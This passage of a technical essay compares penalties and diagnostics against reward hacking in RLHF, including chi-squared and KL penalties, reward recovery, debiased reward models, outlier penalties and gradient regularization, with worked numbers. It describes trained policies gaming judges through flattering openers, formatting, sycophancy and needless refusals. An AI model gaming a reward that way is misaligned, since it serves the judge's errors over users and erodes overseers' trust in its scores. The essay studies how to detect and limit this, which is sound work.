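Chi-squared divergence replaces the logarithm with a square:

χ²(π ‖ ref) = average of (π(y)/ref(y) − 1)² over responses from the reference model

If a policy raises a feature's rate from p to q and otherwise copies the reference model, the chi-squared divergence is (q − p)²/[p(1 − p)]. When every response has the feature (q = 1), this equals 1/p − 1. Huang and colleagues use half this divergence.

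| Base rate | KL to reach 90% | χ² to reach 90% | KL to reach 100% | χ² to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 7.1 | 2.30 | 9 |
| 1% | 3.82 | 80 | 4.61 | 99 |
| 0.01% | 7.96 | 8,099 | 9.21 | 9,999 |

The two measures have different units, so only the pattern down each column is informative. A tenfold drop in the base rate adds 2.30 nats to the KL of a universal feature but multiplies its chi-squared divergence by about ten. If a developer sets a chi-squared penalty just weak enough for an opener with a 10% base rate to become universal, a feature with a 0.01% base rate and the same bonus would reach only 0.11% of responses. Under a KL penalty that lets the opener reach 99%, the rarer feature would reach about 8%.

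A chi-squared penalty is therefore much better at limiting rare exploits, but not at limiting common compliments. It limits rare improvements just as strongly, such as a correct proof that the reference model finds once in 10,000 attempts.

Huang and colleagues recommend chi-squared because a judge is trained on responses that the reference model wrote, so its training data contains few examples of anything rare. They prove that the amount of preference data needed to match a given policy grows in proportion to that policy's average probability ratio, π(y)/ref(y), which equals 1 + χ². This average is 10 for a policy that always uses an opener found in 10% of reference responses, and 10,000 for one that always uses a feature found in 0.01% of them. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO to add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty.

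The proof assumes that the preference labels reflect true quality apart from random noise, and therefore that the judge's errors come from too little data. That assumption doesn't hold for a judge that still overrates compliments after being trained on thousands of them, since more data of the same kind would only make it more confident.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, allow the judge to be wrong in any way, as long as its scores correlate with true reward on the reference model's behavior. They prove that true reward improves if the gain in the judge's score exceeds

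σ × √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores and ρ is the correlation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework and gives σ√(1 − ρ²) as the weight of the penalty. The weaker the correlation, the stronger the penalty has to be.

In the earlier example, quality and a one-point feature with a base rate of 10% each contribute a variance of 0.09 to the judge's score, so σ is 0.42, ρ is 0.71 and the weight is 0.3. Adding the feature to every response raises the average score by 0.9 points. The chi-squared divergence is then 9, so the penalty is 0.3 × √9, which is also 0.9, and the policy gains nothing by adopting the feature alone.

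But a policy that only improves quality gains nothing either. Quality and the feature contribute equal variance, and chi-squared doesn't distinguish them, so the best policy under this penalty raises both. The penalty guarantees that true reward won't fall, but the feature can still spread.

To set the weight, a developer also needs ρ, which requires a sample of true rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. The penalties tended to be less sensitive than KL to the choice of weight and often led to higher true reward.

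### Logging named features with their KL cost

The simplest way to learn which features changed in frequency is to count them. A developer samples responses from the reference model and the policy, measures how often each feature appears, and puts the two rates into the KL formula. The result is how much of the total KL comes from the change in that feature's frequency.

When features overlap, the developer should count how often each combination occurs instead of adding the KL for each feature. In the earlier emoji example, 2% of the reference model's answers have both the opener and emoji, so putting both in every answer takes 3.91 nats. If the total KL is 5 nats, that leaves 1.09 for all other changes. Adding the separate figures would give 5.30 nats, more than the total.

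The samples don't need to be large. Among 4,000 reference responses, a feature with a base rate of 1% appears about 40 times, give or take six. That sampling error changes the estimated KL divergence needed to make the feature universal by only about 0.16 nats. If a feature never appears in those responses, its base rate is probably below 0.075%, so making it universal would take at least 7.2 nats.

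Detection errors matter more. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of responses, a feature with a base rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of 6%, and the KL divergence it requires would appear to be 2.8 nats instead of 4.6. Base rates also vary by prompt, so using a single average understates the KL divergence required.

Cohen and colleagues plotted how often their chat teacher stayed silent and how much KL those silences accounted for. Zhang and colleagues tracked bold text and lists through training but did not track KL. Logging works only for features that someone has thought to name. If the logged features leave much of the KL unexplained, the rest might come from an unnamed habit, but it could also come from better reasoning or harmless drift. Counting features before training, as in Lyu and colleagues' exposure audits, has the same limitation.

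### Recovering what the policy learned to prefer

KL averages the log probability ratio over all responses, but the ratio for an individual response is much more informative. Suppose an opener with a base rate of 10% earns a 0.5-point bonus, and the policy is optimal at β = 0.1, so the opener appears in 94% of answers. The log ratio is about 2.2 for answers with the opener and about −2.8 for those without it. The difference of 5 is the bonus divided by β, so multiplying it by β recovers the bonus, which can't be determined from the KL of 1.96 nats alone.

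*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this ratio without access to either model's probabilities. For each prompt, it mixes one response from the trained model with several from the baseline model and trains a separate network to pick out the trained model's response. To do this well, the network must learn a score that matches the log ratio up to a constant for each prompt.

They then split each score into contributions from features that a person can inspect, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into a small number of active components. Finally, they flag any feature that raises the score on known examples of reward hacking and whose contribution there is at least two standard deviations above its average.

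The scores the method recovered correlated with the original reward at 0.89 or higher in tests on synthetic overoptimization, excessive length and needless refusals. The features it flagged detected hacked outputs with over 90% precision. Retraining the models using these features reduced hacking and kept capabilities within 3% of the original.

Of the methods here, this one comes closest to showing what makes up a given amount of KL, and a developer doesn't need to list features in advance. But the network learns everything that distinguishes the two models, including improvements and drift that the judge ignored. The method relies on known examples to identify a feature as a hack, so if none of them contained a compliment, compliments could appear in the breakdown without being flagged. If training stopped well short of the optimum, the recovered score would reflect what the policy had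 learned so far, not what the judge rewards.

### Removing a feature from the judge's score

Zhang and colleagues deal with the problem before the policy starts training, using a reward model with two outputs. The sum of the outputs must predict human preferences, and an extra term in the loss controls how each one correlates with a count of the pattern. The developer then scores responses only with the output that does not depend on formatting. This reward model brought the preference for bold text and lists close to 50%.

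This method requires a way to count each pattern, which is easy for bold words but not for condescending or flattering sentences. The pattern also has to be common enough. Bold text appeared in fewer than 2% of responses, so many training batches had none, which made the correlation unstable. In one setting, removing the preference for bold text lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 98.3% to 81.5%. Accuracy recovered to 97.5% when the team grouped examples by whether they contained the pattern and skipped the extra term for batches without it.

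Deleting every training pair that contained bold text or lists also removed the preference, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy by about 4 to 8 points in all four test categories.

The team used the corrected reward model to rank eight existing chat models. All four Llama models fell compared with the uncorrected ranking, and the other four rose. Such a correction could still leave some bias, because the reward can be uncorrelated with the number of bold words overall and still rise with bold text on some prompts and fall with it on others. It would also miss any pattern that isn't counted.

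A developer could instead ask experts where the judge is wrong and correct it before training. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study which responses the experts should label. Responses from the original model rarely include the unusual outputs that a judge badly overrates, so the correction misses them and the model then learns to produce them in training. Their method, envelope sampling, starts from the policy that training against the uncorrected judge would produce and gives extra weight to that policy's less likely responses.

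Suppose, in a simple model from the paper, that 100 kinds of bad output together make up 1% of the original model's responses. By the paper's formulas, even 7,100 expert labels on the original model's samples would probably leave enough errors for bad outputs to make up more than a tenth of the trained policy's responses. About 1,540 labels on envelope samples would probably correct all the errors. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, labels on envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while labels on the original model's samples did not.

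The method assumes that true reward is close to the judge's score, which the team acknowledges is usually impossible to check. Common stylistic features need the method less, because experts would see them in ordinary samples. If 10% of responses open with a compliment, 200 samples would include about 20 of them. Whether experts would mark those responses down is harder to know.

### Penalizing unusual internal representations

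Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for reward hacking inside the reward model. They train it to compress each response into a short list of numbers that keeps what predicts human preference and drops the rest. They record the average and spread of these numbers for responses from the supervised model. During reinforcement learning, they penalize each new response more the further it falls from that average, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations between the numbers (the Mahalanobis distance).

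Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, responses that GPT-4 labeled as hacked were consistently outliers on this measure. Miao and colleagues therefore also suggest monitoring the share of responses that are statistical outliers and stopping training if it rises. In ordinary reward models, hacked responses weren't reliably outliers.

GPT-4 compared policies trained with this penalty to policies trained with a KL penalty and the same reward model. On prompts asking for help, it preferred the first group in 51% to 62% of comparisons and the KL-trained policies in 13% to 17%. The gap was much smaller on prompts testing harmlessness, where it preferred the first group in 30% to 33% of comparisons and the KL-trained policies in 24% to 28%.

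The penalty itself doesn't require a list of features, but it may miss common ones. Suppose one of the internal numbers recorded only whether a response had the opener. If the base rate p were 10%, a response with the opener would be 3 standard deviations from the average on that number, which would add 9 to the squared distance. This equals 1/p − 1, the chi-squared divergence when every response has the opener. With 100 such numbers, a typical squared distance would be about 100, and the usual 1% threshold for an outlier would be about 136. An otherwise typical response with the opener would score about 108, below that threshold.

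The compression doesn't necessarily help either. If the people who labeled the data liked compliments, a compliment predicts their preference, so the reward model may retain that feature. GPT-4 also identified the hacked responses by checking for known problems, such as excessive caution, repetition and off-target answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about compliments or headers. Since GPT-4 has stylistic preferences, it may also have favored some habits that the policies picked up.

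### Gradient regularization and reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues' method, gradient regularization, subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared size of the gradient of expected score, which steers the policy away from sharp peaks in the judge's score. To estimate the penalty's effect, the code takes a small trial step along the gradient and measures how much the gradient changes.

Ackermann and colleagues compared it with a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models. The first two columns below give win rates against reference answers on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The last two give true accuracy on grade-school math after training against a language-model judge.

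| Method | Instructions, 1.5B | Instructions, 3B | Math, 0.5B | Math, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Reference resets with KL | 27.1% | 49.2% | – | – |
| Gradient regularization | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The math results are stronger evidence because they measure correct answers. On the general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences for training the reward model and judged the results, so a shift toward a style it favors would look like an improvement.

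In one experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained with separate rule-based rewards for correct answers and for the required format. Without a penalty, training favored the format too heavily. Gradient regularization raised accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2% but made formatting slightly worse, while a KL penalty lowered accuracy to 44.2%.

The method requires no list of features, but it assumes that the judge's errors are sharp, and a steady bonus for compliments isn't. If a single parameter sets the log odds of a compliment, the gradient of the expected bonus is b × q(1 − q), where b is the bonus and q is the share of answers with a compliment. With b = 0.5, the gradient is 0.045 when q is 10%, 0.125 at 50%, and 0.0005 at 99.9%. The penalty might slow the spread of compliments at first, but it almost vanishes once nearly every answer has one. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their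 method could favor flat but incorrect peaks and even cause reward hacking, though they didn't observe this.

They also found that reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, steer training away from sharp peaks. On summarization, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate, judged by a stronger reward model, from 62.2% to 78.1%, but made no real difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.5% and 82.0%). No β they tried worked as well as resets for the Pythia model, so the benefit seems to come from how training proceeds, not just from a weaker penalty.

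Resetting the reference model makes KL readings less useful for tracking habits. If a compliment has spread from 10% to 90% of answers before a reset, the new reference model already includes it at 90%. Raising it to 100% adds only 0.11 nats to the reading. A developer who uses resets should also measure KL from the original model.

### A more cautious reference model

The cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues would use as the reference model keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of how people behave. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, rather than averaging over every possible explanation. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

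If the true explanation is in the set, the cautious model never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would. A policy's KL from the cautious model is then at least its KL from the person, so limiting the KL from the model also limits the KL from the person. The cautious model also gives zero probability to anything the person would never do, so no policy with finite KL from the model can do it.

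The extra protection is small for a compliment. Suppose that under three plausible explanations, people open 12%, 10% and 6% of their answers with "Great question!" The cautious model would adopt the lowest rate, 6%, so using the opener in every answer would take 2.81 nats, compared with 2.30 from a 10% base rate. The proposal targets behavior that trusted people would never show, but many of them write compliments.

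It is also untested, and the exact version is impossible to compute. Cohen and colleagues say that approximating it may take new ideas. A group of separately trained models might be a start, but where mistakes could be catastrophic, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group without a strong argument that it covers all the plausible explanations. The system would also need people to answer its requests for help, although the chance of a request falls toward zero over time.
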